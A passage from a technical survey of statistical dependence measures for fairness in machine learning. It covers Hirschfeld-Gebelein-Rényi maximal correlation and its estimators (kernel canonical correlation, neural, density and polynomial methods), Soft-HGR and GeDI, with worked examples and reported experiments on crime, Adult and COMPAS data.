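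Distance covariance has no bandwidth to choose, but its size still depends on the units of Z. Distance correlation removes the units by dividing dCov²(Z,S) by the square root of dCov²(Z,Z)·dCov²(S,S), then taking the square root. It lies between 0 and 1, and dividing Z by 10 leaves it unchanged. In the coin example it is about 0.22. Reversible nonlinear changes to Z and noise in extra coordinates can still alter it, so it does not rank leaks by how well a predictor could exploit them.

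## Maximal correlation

Unlike distance correlation, maximal correlation stays the same under any reversible change to a representation Z, because it searches over every function of Z and every function of the sensitive attribute S:

HGR(Z,S) = sup corr(f(Z), g(S)).

The supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all functions f and g for which f(Z) and g(S) have finite, positive variance. HGR lies between 0 and 1, since replacing f with −f turns a negative correlation into a positive one. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) describes HGR geometrically as the cosine of the angle between the space of mean-zero functions of Z and the space of mean-zero functions of S.

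The initials HGR stand for H. O. Hirschfeld, Hans Gebelein and Alfréd Rényi. Hirschfeld studied maximal correlation for discrete variables in 1935, and Gebelein introduced it for continuous ones in 1941 under the name "Maximal-Korrelation". Rényi then treated arbitrary pairs of variables. *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (Huang, Makur and colleagues, 2019) traces several independent rediscoveries, including the statistical method known as correspondence analysis.

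### Rényi's postulates

*On Measures of Dependence* (Rényi, 1959) lists seven properties that a measure of dependence should have and shows that maximal correlation has them all. HSIC with Gaussian kernels has four of these properties.

| | Postulate | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is defined for any Z and S that are not constant | yes |
| B | Swapping Z and S leaves it unchanged | yes |
| C | It lies between 0 and 1 | yes |
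| D | It is 0 exactly when Z and S are independent | yes |
| E | It is 1 if either variable is a function of the other | no |
| F | Reversible changes to Z alone or S alone leave it unchanged | no |
| G | If Z and S are jointly normal, it is the absolute value of their correlation | no |

HSIC fails postulate E even with other kernels. With one-hot kernels, a fair coin and an exact copy of it have an HSIC of 0.25 instead of 1. HSIC also fails F, because dividing Z by 10 changes its value. The same division leaves HGR unchanged, because every function of Z/10 is also a function of Z, and vice versa. Processing Z can never raise HGR, because any function of the processed Z is also a function of Z. Likewise, adding a coordinate to Z can never lower HGR.

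More than one measure satisfies Rényi's seven postulates. Rényi believed that E. H. Linfoot's coefficient, √(1 − exp(−2I)) with I the mutual information in nats, satisfied them all, as maximal correlation does. Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence*, stated that only maximal correlation does so among the measures Rényi considered. Bell was right about Linfoot's coefficient. A fair coin and its copy have mutual information ln 2, so the coefficient is √0.75, or about 0.87, but postulate E requires 1. *Discovering Potential Correlations via Hypercontractivity* (2017) later constructed other measures that satisfy every postulate. These use the largest attainable ratio I(U;S)/I(U;Z), where U is any variable that depends on S only through Z.

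HGR² is a share of variance, not an upper limit on the share of information that gets through. Elza Erkip and Thomas Cover equated the two in 1998, and later papers relied on their result. Anantharam and colleagues refuted it with a small example in which HGR² is 0.6 but the share of information can reach about 0.63.

### The singular-value form

For discrete variables, nobody has to search over functions. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that HGR is the second-largest singular value of the matrix

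Q(z,s) = P(z,s) / √(P(z)·P(s)).

To see why, restrict f and g to functions with mean 0 and variance 1, which does not change the supremum. Their correlation is then

E[f(Z)g(S)] = Σ u(z)·Q(z,s)·v(s), with u(z) = f(z)√P(z) and v(s) = g(s)√P(s).

The variance condition makes u and v unit vectors. Over all unit vectors, the largest possible sum is the top singular value of Q, which is always 1. The constant functions f = g = 1 attain it, but they are uninformative about dependence. Requiring f and g to have mean 0 excludes them, because it makes u and v orthogonal to the top singular vectors. The largest sum under both conditions is the second singular value of Q.

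Suppose Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and S is Z² with a 10% chance of being flipped. The covariance of Z and S is 0 with or without the flips. The matrix Q is as follows.

| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = −1 | 0.095 | 0.653 |
| Z = 0 | 0.858 | 0.073 |
| Z = 1 | 0.095 | 0.653 |

The squared singular values of a matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, which here is 1.612. Q has two columns, so it has only two singular values. The larger is 1, so the other is √0.612, or about 0.78. This second singular value is HGR, and it is also the ordinary correlation between Z² and S.

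The same calculation works for any discrete Z and S. The squared entries of Q add up to 1 + χ², where

χ² = Σ (P(z,s) − P(z)P(s))² / (P(z)P(s))

is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and independence. The squares of all the singular values after the first therefore sum to χ², so HGR² is at most χ². Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, call these squares principal inertia components and use them to study which functions of a hidden variable an observer can estimate.

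Huang and colleagues write the whole joint distribution in terms of these components:

P(z,s) = P(z)·P(s)·[1 + σ₁f₁(z)g₁(s) + σ₂f₂(z)g₂(s) + …].

Here σ₁ is HGR, and f₁ and g₁ are the functions that attain it. The pair f₂ and g₂ has the largest correlation among functions uncorrelated with f₁ and g₁, and so on. HSIC's sum of squared correlations would equal χ² if every kernel weight were 1 and the features spanned every function of finite variance. HGR depends only on the largest term of the expansion.

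Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, criticise the fairness penalty of Baharlouei and colleagues for using only this largest term. Their own method penalises several terms, which they justify with a result of Huang and colleagues that mutual information is close to half the sum of the squared terms when dependence is weak. Penalising more than one term makes no difference for a binary attribute, because Q has only one singular value after the first.

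### Normal variables and added noise

Continuous variables also have singular values, provided that χ² is finite. For jointly normal Z and S with correlation ρ, the singular values are |ρ|, ρ², |ρ|³ and so on, and their squares sum to χ² = ρ²/(1 − ρ²). HGR is therefore |ρ|, as postulate G requires, and the functions that attain it are linear.

Maximal correlation (HGR) gives a simple way to calibrate noise. *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, 2015) considers releasing X + λN, where N is independent noise with the same distribution as X. If both are normal, HGR between X and the released value is 1/√(1 + λ²), so reducing it to 0.1 takes noise with about ten times the standard deviation of X. Large noise does not always lower HGR. If instead X lies between 0 and 1 and N is +1 or −1, then for any known λ above 1 the two possible ranges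 of X + λN do not overlap, so anyone can tell which noise value occurred and subtract it, and HGR stays at 1.

Asoodeh and colleagues also prove that correlations multiply along a chain. If Z depends on S only through the encoder's input X, then

HGR(Z,S) ≤ HGR(Z,X) · HGR(X,S).

A noisy encoder with HGR(Z,X) = 0.1 therefore keeps the HGR between Z and every attribute of the person at or below 0.1, including attributes nobody thought to protect. The same limit applies to the label the representation is meant to predict. The inequality gives no useful bound for a deterministic encoder, because HGR(Z,X) is then 1.

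### Binary attributes

For a given g, Rényi shows that the function of Z most correlated with g(S) is its conditional average, E[g(S)|Z]. The squared correlation is then Var(E[g(S)|Z])/Var(g(S)), and HGR² is the largest such ratio over all g. If S is binary, every non-constant g has the form a + bS. Neither a nor b affects the ratio, so

HGR² = Var(E[S|Z]) / Var(S).

This is the share of the variance of S that the best predictor explains.

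In the coin example, where Z has variance 1 when S = 0 and variance 4 when S = 1, numerical integration gives HGR² ≈ 0.16, so HGR is about 0.40. Simpler functions of Z come close, since S has a correlation of 0.34 with Z² and 0.39 with |Z|.

The formula also implies that, for binary S, an adversary that predicts S from Z with squared error has a minimum expected error of Var(S)·(1 − HGR²). Baharlouei and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for discrete Z. Training an encoder against an ideal adversary of this kind, which is a common method, therefore minimises HGR.

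HGR gives sensible values in cases where HSIC did not. It is 0.71 when the two groups occupy alternating narrow bands and 0.40 in the coin example, so the stronger leak has the higher value. In Liu and Ruan's counterexample, adding the second informative feature raises HGR from 0.80 to 0.84 but lowers HSIC.

Group size still affects maximal correlation, though usually less than it affects HSIC. If S = 1 covers only 5% of the population in the coin example, HSIC falls by a factor of 28, while HGR² falls only from 0.16 to 0.13. If instead the narrow group is the 5% minority, HGR² falls to 0.024, a factor of nearly 7.

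### Attributes with more than two values

When S takes more than two values, transforming it becomes important. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which, in this notation, S is normally distributed and Z = arctan(S²) + πU, where U is a fair coin flip. The tangent of Z is S², so HGR is 1. But Z depends on S only through S², which does not include its sign. If S has mean 0, then E[S|Z] = 0 for every value of Z, and an adversary that predicts S itself detects no dependence. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the paper's bound limits the correlation between S and its best prediction to about 0.14, while HGR is still 1.

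Transforming only one of the variables can miss dependence, whichever one is transformed. When a point is uniformly distributed in a disc, each coordinate is mean independent of the other, so no function of one is correlated with the other. But the squares of the coordinates have a correlation of −1/3, since a point far out in one direction has less room in the other. Rényi credits P. Bártfai with calculating that no pair of functions has a correlation larger in absolute value, so HGR is 1/3.

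### The rare-group example

Suppose a sensitive attribute S has one rare category with probability e, and the remaining people divide equally between two large categories. Whether someone belongs to the rare category can be determined exactly from the representation Z, but Z contains no other information about S. Let f(Z) be 1 if Z indicates that a person is in the rare category and 0 otherwise, and let g(S) be 1 if the person is actually in it and 0 otherwise. f(Z) and g(S) are always equal, so their correlation is 1, and HGR = 1 for any e above zero.

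Yet the joint distribution is close to independence. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Here the difference is largest for the event that exactly one of Z and S is in the rare category, which has probability 0 under the joint distribution and would have probability 2e(1 − e) if Z and S were independent. With e = 0.001, the distance is about 0.002. Knowing Z raises the chance of guessing S correctly from 49.95% to 50.05%.

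One reading is that HGR should be high here, because Z completely exposes one person in a thousand, and the safety of the other 999 does not help that person. HSIC with one-hot kernels is about 0.000003 in this example. Because it averages over the population, it has the same value when S and Z are two fair coins that agree 50.17% of the time, a leak that tells an observer almost nothing about anyone. HGR distinguishes the two cases, with a value of 1 for the exposed minority and 0.0035 for the coins.

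Anantharam and colleagues describe a result of Witsenhausen that gives HGR = 1 a practical meaning. One agent sees Z and another sees S for many independent copies of (Z,S). Without communicating, each must give a yes-or-no answer that does not become practically certain in advance. The agents can make their probability of agreement approach 1 if and only if HGR = 1. In the rare-group example with e = 0.001, both could report whether any of the first 693 people belongs to the rare category. The answer is yes about half the time, and the two always agree. With a smaller e, they can do the same with more people.

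One objection is that HGR is of little use as a scale because it cannot distinguish a slight leak from a total one. It would also be 1 if Z revealed S completely for everyone. Mutual information does distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.011 bits for the rare-group leak and 1.01 bits for the complete one. Using all the singular values helps less than one might expect, because χ² is 1 for the rare-group leak and 2 for the complete one, regardless of e.

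Rényi knew that a value of 1 need not mean complete dependence, and wrote that requiring it to seemed natural "at the first sight" but was too restrictive. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) gives Witsenhausen's general result that, under mild conditions, HGR is 1 exactly when the joint distribution splits into separate blocks, as it does here. Rényi's example shows why some condition is necessary. He takes a point (Z,S) uniformly distributed in a region that narrows to a cusp at the origin along the line Z = S. Near the tip, Z is tiny almost exactly when S is tiny. The correlation between these two events approaches 1 as the threshold for "tiny" shrinks, so HGR = 1, although no single pair of functions attains it and no group of positive probability is perfectly exposed.

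HGR also takes a maximum where one might want a total. If a representation consists of independent parts, each depending on a different attribute, the HGR between the whole representation and all the attributes together is the largest HGR between any part and its attribute. Ten such attributes that each leak as much as S does in the coin example give an HGR of 0.40, the same as one attribute, even though their combined mutual information is ten times as large.

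### Discontinuity and its limits

In the rare-group example, the joint distribution approaches independence as e approaches zero, but HGR stays at 1 for every positive e and drops to 0 only when e is zero. Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, regard such jumps as a serious defect because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can reverse a statistical conclusion. They replace Rényi's postulates with four of their own, one of which requires continuity. Distance correlation satisfies all four, but maximal correlation does not.

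The main advantage of HGR is that an encoder cannot hide a leak from it by stretching or squashing Z, but this comes with discontinuity. Arató and colleagues report a theorem that no measure can be zero only at independence, unchanged by every reversible transformation, and continuous in their sense. HGR has the first two properties, so it must lack the third. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (Chang and Chen, 2024) uses the fact that HGR is lower semicontinuous, which means that a tiny change in the distribution can raise it sharply but cannot lower it sharply. A distribution with a low HGR may therefore be very close to distributions where HGR is 1. This also makes HGR hard to estimate from samples.

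For many sensitive attributes, however, the jump near independence cannot occur. Let p be the probability of the rarest category of S. An argument by Asoodeh and colleagues implies that

HGR² ≤ χ² ≤ 2·TV/p,

where TV is the total variation distance from independence. If S is sex and the groups are equal in size, a distance of 0.001 limits HGR to about 0.06. The bound is useless in the rare-group example because p is then e itself.

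The same calculation shows that HGR can be low even when Z fully exposes a small minority. Suppose S is binary with equal groups, and Z marks a fraction e = 0.001 of people, all of whom have S = 1, and reveals nothing further about the rest. Those people are as exposed as the rare category was, but HGR² is only e/(1 − e), so HGR is about 0.03. HGR is guaranteed to be high for a fully exposed minority only when S itself defines that minority, as a separate category or a range of values.

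Continuous attributes raise the opposite problem, since they contain arbitrarily small groups. If S is age and Z marks exactly the people over 100, HGR is 1, no matter how little Z reveals about everyone else's age. Conditioning on a label Y, as equalized odds requires, can also create small groups. *On Conditional Correlations* (Yu, 2018) proves that for a discrete Y, the conditional version of HGR equals the highest HGR at any single value of Y, so the label with the strongest dependence between Z and S determines the result for the whole population, however rare that label is.

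## Kernel canonical correlation and other estimates of maximal correlation

Maximal correlation (HGR) is a property of a distribution, so in practice it has to be estimated from samples. The largest sample correlation over all functions is useless as an estimate, because it is 1 whenever the values of Z are all distinct, even if the variables are independent. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) raise this as one of their objections to HGR as a fairness measure in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*.

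Dividing Z into more bins makes the problem worse. Suppose S is binary and independent of Z, and the function of Z must be constant within each bin. With n people in m occupied bins, the squared sample HGR then averages (m − 1)/(n − 1). For 1,000 people, the average is 0.009 with 10 bins, 0.1 with 100 bins, and 1 when everyone has a separate bin.

Using too few bins causes the opposite error. In the coin example, Z has variance 1 when S = 0 and variance 4 when S = 1. Two bins that meet at zero give an HGR of 0, because each group has half its members on each side. Three bins with edges at −1.36 and 1.36 give 0.34, and the true value is 0.40. Every practical estimator restricts the functions, and the restriction determines which kinds of dependence the estimator can detect.

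### Kernel canonical correlation

Francis Bach and Michael Jordan introduced kernel canonical correlation (KCC) in 2002 for independent component analysis, which recovers separate signals, such as individual voices, from mixed recordings. KCC is the largest correlation between f(Z) and g(S) when f and g come from the function spaces (RKHSs) of two kernels.

On a sample, f only needs to be a weighted sum of the kernel features of the n observations, since anything else in f would add to its norm without changing its values on the sample. Let α be the weights for f and β those for g, and let K̃ and L̃ be the centred kernel matrices HKH and HLH that also appear in the HSIC estimate. The centred values of f on the sample are then K̃α, those of g are L̃β, and their correlation is

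αᵀK̃L̃β / √(αᵀK̃²α · βᵀL̃²β).

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a generalised eigenproblem, meaning one with a matrix on both sides:

K̃L̃β = ρ·K̃²α and L̃K̃α = ρ·L̃²β.

The largest solution ρ is the sample KCC. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct values of Z, it is always 1, because K̃ has rank n − 1 and so K̃α can equal any list of n numbers that average zero, including L̃β. An RKHS with a Gaussian kernel contains a function through any finite set of points, so restricting f to this space does not prevent overfitting.

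Such functions tend to have very large norms, however, so the remedy is to penalise the norm. Regularised KCC maximises

Cov(f(Z), g(S)) / √[(Var f(Z) + ε‖f‖²)·(Var g(S) + ε‖g‖²)],

which replaces K̃² in the eigenproblem with K̃² + nεK̃, and L̃² with L̃² + nεL̃.

A larger ε reduces overfitting but moves the result further from HGR. Kenji Fukumizu, Bach and Arthur Gretton proved in 2007 that the estimated functions converge to the best functions for the population if ε goes to zero more slowly than n^(−1/3). Their theorem assumes that only one pair of functions attains the maximum, up to scaling, and a technical condition that holds whenever the chi-squared divergence χ² is finite. The theorem gives little help in choosing ε for a particular dataset because it concerns only the rate, and multiplying every ε by 100 would leave the rate unchanged.

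The penalty also makes KCC depend on the scale of Z, a weakness of HSIC. With the kernel (1 + zz')² on Z and the one-hot kernel on S, the population KCC in the coin example is 0.34 without a penalty, whatever the units of Z. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.31, and dividing Z by 10 lowers it to 0.04. After the division, a function of Z needs much larger coefficients to have the same variance, and the penalty applies to those coefficients.

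### COCO, HSIC, KCC and NOCCO

KCC is closely related to HSIC, the sum of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance operator C. Let Σ_Z and Σ_S be the covariance operators of the kernel features of Z and of S. The normalised cross-covariance operator V satisfies

C = Σ_Z^(1/2) · V · Σ_S^(1/2),

so V contains correlations where C contains covariances. The largest singular value of V is KCC. The sum of its squared singular values goes by the operator's abbreviation, NOCCO. The largest singular value of C is the constrained covariance, COCO, which is the largest covariance between functions of norm 1. The table shows the four measures with their values in the coin example, for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 on Z, a one-hot kernel on S and no penalty.

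| | Largest singular value | Sum of squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Without variance normalisation (C) | COCO: 0.11 | HSIC: 0.012 |
| With variance normalisation (V) | KCC: 0.40 | NOCCO: 0.16 |

Because S is binary, each number in the right column is the square of the number to its left. The choice of column matters only for attributes with three or more values.

Normalisation matters for any attribute. With characteristic kernels, KCC equals HGR in the population. Fukumizu, Gretton, Xiaohai Sun and Bernhard Schölkopf showed in 2007 that NOCCO equals χ² under a similar condition. Neither value depends on the choice of characteristic kernel, whereas the values of HSIC and COCO do. Estimates of KCC and NOCCO still depend on the kernel and on ε. As ε grows, ε times the regularised KCC approaches COCO, so a heavily regularised KCC behaves like an unnormalised measure.

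The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC), which David Lopez-Paz, Philipp Hennig and Schölkopf introduced in 2013, is an approximation that requires less computation. It replaces each value with its rank, passes the ranks through randomly chosen sine waves and computes the largest canonical correlation between the two resulting sets of features. Using ranks removes the effect of units, but the result varies with which waves are drawn.

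### Density estimation with the chi-squared bound

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, used HGR to extend fairness penalties to attributes such as financial status, which earlier methods had to split into groups at arbitrary thresholds. Their method estimates the joint density and then treats it much like a discrete table. According to *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019), the method places a Gaussian on every observation, with a width set by Silverman's rule, a standard formula based on the sample's size and spread. Evaluating the sum of these Gaussians on a grid gives a version of the matrix Q from the singular-value form of HGR. The second-largest singular value of Q estimates HGR.

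For training, Mary and colleagues penalise χ², an upper bound on HGR² that can be computed without singular values. The bound is close when dependence is weak. For normal variables with correlation 0.1, HGR² is 0.01 and χ² is 0.0101. At correlation 0.9, HGR² is 0.81 but χ² is 4.26, so the penalty is much heavier when dependence is strong. Grari and colleagues warn that this may rule out useful models. When S is binary, χ² and HGR² are equal.

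Smoothing lowers the estimate. Placing a Gaussian bump on each observation has the same effect as adding independent noise to the data, and such noise cannot raise HGR. If two variables are jointly normal, adding noise with 0.3 times their standard deviation to both lowers their HGR by about 8%. The reduction is larger for finer patterns. In the earlier example with two groups in alternating narrow bands, the same amount of noise on Z alone reduces HGR from 0.71 to 0.16. Narrower bumps would preserve the bands but also bring the estimate closer to 1 on any sample, including one with no dependence.

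### Adversarial networks

Grari and colleagues replaced the density estimate with neural networks in two ways. One uses the identity

χ² = sup { E_joint[f] − E_indep[f + f²/4] },

where f is a function of both variables, the first average is over real pairs and the second is over pairs that match one person's prediction with another person's attribute. The best f is 2(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the joint density to the density under independence. A network that maximises the expression therefore learns this ratio without estimating either density.

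Their other method estimates HGR itself. Two networks, f and g, each produce one number per person in a training batch. The algorithm standardises both sets of numbers to mean 0 and variance 1, then adjusts the networks to raise the average product, which is the correlation. It alternates these adjustments with updates to the predictor that reduce its error plus a multiple of that correlation.

Grari and colleagues tested the estimator on 500 generated pairs from each of four nonlinear patterns. Without noise the true HGR was 1, and the networks reached it on two irregular patterns where RDC and the density method fell short. With noise, the networks gave the highest estimates. Grari and colleagues treat these as the closest to the true HGR because, they argue, a restricted set of functions cannot exceed it. This is correct for the population, but on a sample a flexible network can exceed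 the true HGR by fitting noise.

In *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) used a neural network to estimate maximal correlation for noisy points around a circle. The estimate exceeded the correlation given by the functions that had generated the data. The learned functions were also unstable and correlated poorly on new points from the same distribution.

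The choice of estimator can considerably change the result of a fairness audit. The table gives results from Grari and colleagues for predicting violent crime in 1,994 US communities, with the share of an ethnic group as the sensitive attribute. The last three columns give estimates of the HGR between the prediction and the attribute on test data.

| Training penalty | Mean squared error | HGR by density | HGR by RDC | HGR by networks |
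|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| HGR by networks | 0.781 | 0.097 | 0.171 | 0.356 |
| χ² by density | 0.778 | 0.115 | 0.177 | 0.371 |

For the same predictions, the network estimate is more than three times the density estimate. The networks may have found dependence that smoothing removed, or they may have fitted noise in a test set of about 400 communities. These numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Both penalties doubled the prediction error.

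Grari and colleagues acknowledge that none of these estimates is fully reliable, and they add a simpler check called FairQuant. It sorts the test set by the attribute, splits it into 50 equal groups and averages the absolute differences between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean. On the crime data, FairQuant fell from 0.353 to 0.039 with the network penalty and to 0.064 with the χ² penalty. But each group has only about eight communities, so the group means are noisy. FairQuant would also miss a difference in variance like the one in the coin example.

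On a larger dataset of 74,000 census tracts, the estimators agreed more closely. The task was to predict child poverty, with the percentage of women as the sensitive attribute. The network penalty lowered HGR from 0.181 to 0.046 as measured by the density estimate, and from 0.212 to 0.057 as measured by the network estimate, while the error rose from 0.274 to 0.526.

In their 2020 work on representations, Grari and colleagues gave the network f the whole vector Z as input. They also proved that the estimator is consistent by showing that a large enough network can approximate the true HGR as closely as desired and that, for a fixed architecture, the sample estimate converges to the best value that architecture can reach. The proof does not establish how large the network or the sample must be, and it assumes that training finds the best weights.

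In an artificial test, S shifted one input feature by 3·sin(S) among people with a positive label. The adversary's g learned the sine function. An adversary that predicts S directly cannot apply such a transformation to S. Training against the adversary with g lowered the estimated HGR between Z and S from 0.52 to 0.05 and reduced accuracy from 79% to 68%.

Another experiment used images of digits whose colour matched the digit in training but was random in testing. The attribute was a vector of three colour coordinates. When the colour cue was strongest, test accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training, 64.5% with the best competing method and 73.0% with the HGR penalty. The penalty therefore made the model rely less on colour, but test accuracy does not measure how much colour information Z retained.

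On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the penalty on Z lowered HGR from 0.363 to 0.063 by the network estimate. Penalising only the prediction lowered it to 0.147, with slightly worse accuracy. Like the 2019 scores, these figures probably describe the predictions rather than Z, since the two sets of scores for the unpenalised network match on three other datasets. If so, they do not show how much another predictor could recover about the sensitive attribute from Z.

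### Exact calculation for discrete attributes

Overfitting is much less of a problem when both variables take only a few values. Baharlouei and colleagues penalise HGR between S and the class a model assigns. At each training step, they average the model's class probabilities within each group, build the matrix Q from these averages and compute its second singular vector. They then adjust the model to lower the corresponding singular value, without needing an adversarial network.

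When S is binary and coded as +1 and −1, the best weight for each class is half the average of S among the people assigned to it, so each step has an exact formula. Bringing the gradient below a tolerance δ then takes on the order of 1/δ² steps, compared with 1/δ⁴ for the general discrete method.

With two classes and two groups, the binning formula gives an average spurious HGR² of 1/(n − 1), or about 0.00003 for 32,000 people. But this covers only one model's decisions. If Z is a vector of continuous numbers, a small table of probabilities can't describe it, and HGR is again hard to estimate.

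A small neural network was tested on the Adult dataset, which contains census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Without the penalty, one sex's rate of positive predictions was 31% of the other's. The penalty raised this ratio to 80%, but test accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.3% and training time rose from 731 to 915 seconds.

Baharlouei and colleagues also compared penalties based on HGR, HSIC and Pearson correlation, using logistic regression on Adult and two banking datasets. The HGR penalty gave better accuracy at the same level of fairness. The other two often stopped improving fairness beyond a certain point, which the researchers attribute to nonlinear dependence that these measures miss.

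That explanation does not work for a yes-or-no decision and a binary attribute. Two binary variables are independent whenever their covariance is zero. With one-hot kernels,

HSIC = 4·Cov(Ŷ,S)² and HGR² = Cov(Ŷ,S)² / (Var(Ŷ)·Var(S)),

so all three measures reach zero together. A more likely cause is that the competing penalties applied to the model's continuous score, which can be uncorrelated with S even when the thresholded decision is not. The paper does not name the kernel for its HSIC baseline, so the experiment is weak evidence against HSIC with characteristic kernels.

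### Soft-HGR

Lee and colleagues wanted a penalty that covers several pairs of functions, including cases where the variables are continuous. The exact definition then requires the functions of each variable to have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with one another, which is hard to enforce during gradient training. They therefore used Soft-HGR, a relaxation from 2019 that replaces these constraints with a penalty:

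max { E[f(Z)ᵀg(S)] − ½·tr(Cov(f(Z))·Cov(g(S))) }.

Here f and g produce vectors whose coordinates have mean 0. With one coordinate, if f(Z) and g(S) have standard deviations a and b and correlation ρ, the expression equals abρ − a²b²/2. Its maximum over a and b is ρ²/2, at ab = ρ. Maximizing over f and g therefore gives HGR²/2, which is 0.08 in the coin example. With k coordinates, the maximum is half the sum of the k largest squared singular values, not counting the trivial one.

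Their experiment on the crime data used 1,794 communities for training and 200 for testing. The networks f and g took five steps for every step of the predictor, so that they could adapt to the changing features. Each network had a single output, so the experiment penalised one pair of functions, although the authors criticise Baharlouei and colleagues for doing the same.

Soft-HGR did no better than the χ² method of Mary and colleagues on that method's own density-based measure of fairness, but somewhat better when fairness was measured by an estimate of mutual information. It was also about five times faster. The difference in speed should be larger for representations with many coordinates, because the χ² method evaluates every observation at every grid point, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

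Soft-HGR had a clearer advantage when attribute data was scarce. Lee and colleagues first trained a model without a fairness penalty, then gave it five more training steps using only ten examples with a known attribute. Soft-HGR outperformed the χ² method on both fairness measures. This may matter where law or ethics limits the collection of sensitive data, though ten examples are far too few to verify that the dependence is small.

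For discrete data, they replace gradient training with an eigenvalue decomposition. It finds the exact features that maximize the sum of squared correlations with the label, minus a multiple of the same sum for the sensitive attribute S. This method ran at least ten times faster than an earlier one that alters the data before training, with similar results on COMPAS and better results on Adult.

### Polynomial estimates and other recent work

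Giuliani and Lombardi restrict f and g to polynomials, usually up to degree five. Maximising the correlation is then ordinary canonical correlation analysis on the powers of each variable. The degree controls overfitting, and users can plot the resulting functions or read their coefficients. The estimate can only rise as the degree increases, but on three fairness datasets it changed little beyond degree three.

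In a comparison of the main estimators on artificial data with known relationships, the density method often gave values that were too low, while RDC and the networks varied from run to run on identical data. The polynomial estimate was stable and close to the correct value except for y = sin(x²), which oscillates too quickly for a polynomial of degree five. A faster version that transforms only one variable at a time failed on the circle, where neither coordinate is a function of the other.

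The table shows how much such restrictions matter in two of the earlier examples. Its values are calculated for the whole population, so they have no sampling error.

| Functions of Z | Coin example | Alternating bands |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| Polynomials up to degree 5 | 0.39 | 0.00001 |
| Any function, after noise of 0.3 on Z | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Any function | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Polynomials recover almost all the dependence in the coin example and almost none in the bands, even though S can be predicted far more accurately from the bands. Someone who checked a representation only with degree-five polynomials would rank the two leaks in the wrong order.

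Giuliani and Lombardi also used their estimate in training, adding a penalty whenever HGR exceeded a chosen limit. On the crime data, where the limit was 0.3, the polynomial estimate was 0.28 on the training data but 0.37 on held-out data. A neural network penalty gave 0.30 and 0.46. On the much larger Adult and census datasets, held-out values stayed within the limit. The numbers for different penalties are not directly comparable, because each penalty was scored with its own estimator.

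Other recent papers still use HGR. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a new penalty with baselines that include mutual information, distance covariance and a neural estimate of HGR. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) uses HGR to justify a method that alters the data before training, and reports a better balance of accuracy and fairness for three types of regression model. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) cautions that computing fairness measures for continuous attributes can become impractical, depending on the measure and its parameters.

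### GeDI and the case for a narrower measure

Giuliani and colleagues argue that HGR can also measure the wrong thing, because it cannot isolate an effect on the average. Better estimation would not fix this. Suppose Z in the coin example is an insurance price, measured relative to some baseline. Both groups pay the same on average, but prices vary more in one group. There may be an acceptable reason for this, such as a wider range of risks, and a regulator might care only about average prices, but HGR is still 0.40.

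HGR also does not depend on scale. If a price rises by €10 for every year of a customer's age, HGR between price and age is 1. It is still 1 if the price rises by only one cent per year of age, though customers would hardly notice the difference.

Both objections are reasonable for a final output such as a price, score or salary, where the size of a difference has a direct meaning. They are much weaker for a representation, because a later predictor can multiply Z by 1,000 or square it, turning a small difference in scale or a difference only in variance into a large difference in decisions.

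Their alternative is the Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI). The user chooses functions of the attribute, such as S, S² and S³, and fits the output Y to them by least squares:

Y ≈ c + w₁S + w₂S² + w₃S³.

GeDI is the sum of the absolute values of the weights w. If S is the only function, GeDI is |Cov(S,Y)|/Var(S), the absolute slope of the regression of Y on S. For a binary attribute, this is the absolute difference between the two groups' average Y. If Y is also a yes-or-no decision, GeDI equals the demographic parity gap.

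In the insurance example, GeDI falls from 10 to 0.01 when the price increase falls from €10 to one cent. The user can also restrict each weight separately, for instance to let prices rise steadily with age but not single out the middle-aged. Calculating GeDI requires only a linear regression, so the result is the same every time.

The trade-off is that a GeDI of zero does not guarantee independence. GeDI is zero in the coin example because it never transforms Y. With a continuous attribute, it can even miss an effect on the average if the chosen functions do not match the shape of that effect. Its value also depends on units, because a slope of €10 per year becomes €100 per decade. With several powers of S, GeDI adds weights that have different units, so expressing age in decades instead of years can change which of two models appears fairer.

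A simple formula does not prevent overfitting either. Giuliani and colleagues trained models with GeDI limited to 20% of a reference value, which was the original data's GeDI computed with only the linear term. For a neural network on the crime data with a binary race attribute, a penalty brought GeDI to 10% in training and 24% on held-out data. With the percentage of Black residents as a continuous attribute and polynomials up to degree five, GeDI was 18% in training but 92% on held-out data.

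## Measures that transform only the attribute

GeDI transforms the attribute and leaves a model's output as it is. Sadeghi and colleagues do the same with a whole representation. Their measure, Dep, adds up squared covariances between each coordinate of Z and functions of S:

Dep(Z,S) = Σⱼ Σ_b Cov(Zⱼ, b(S))².

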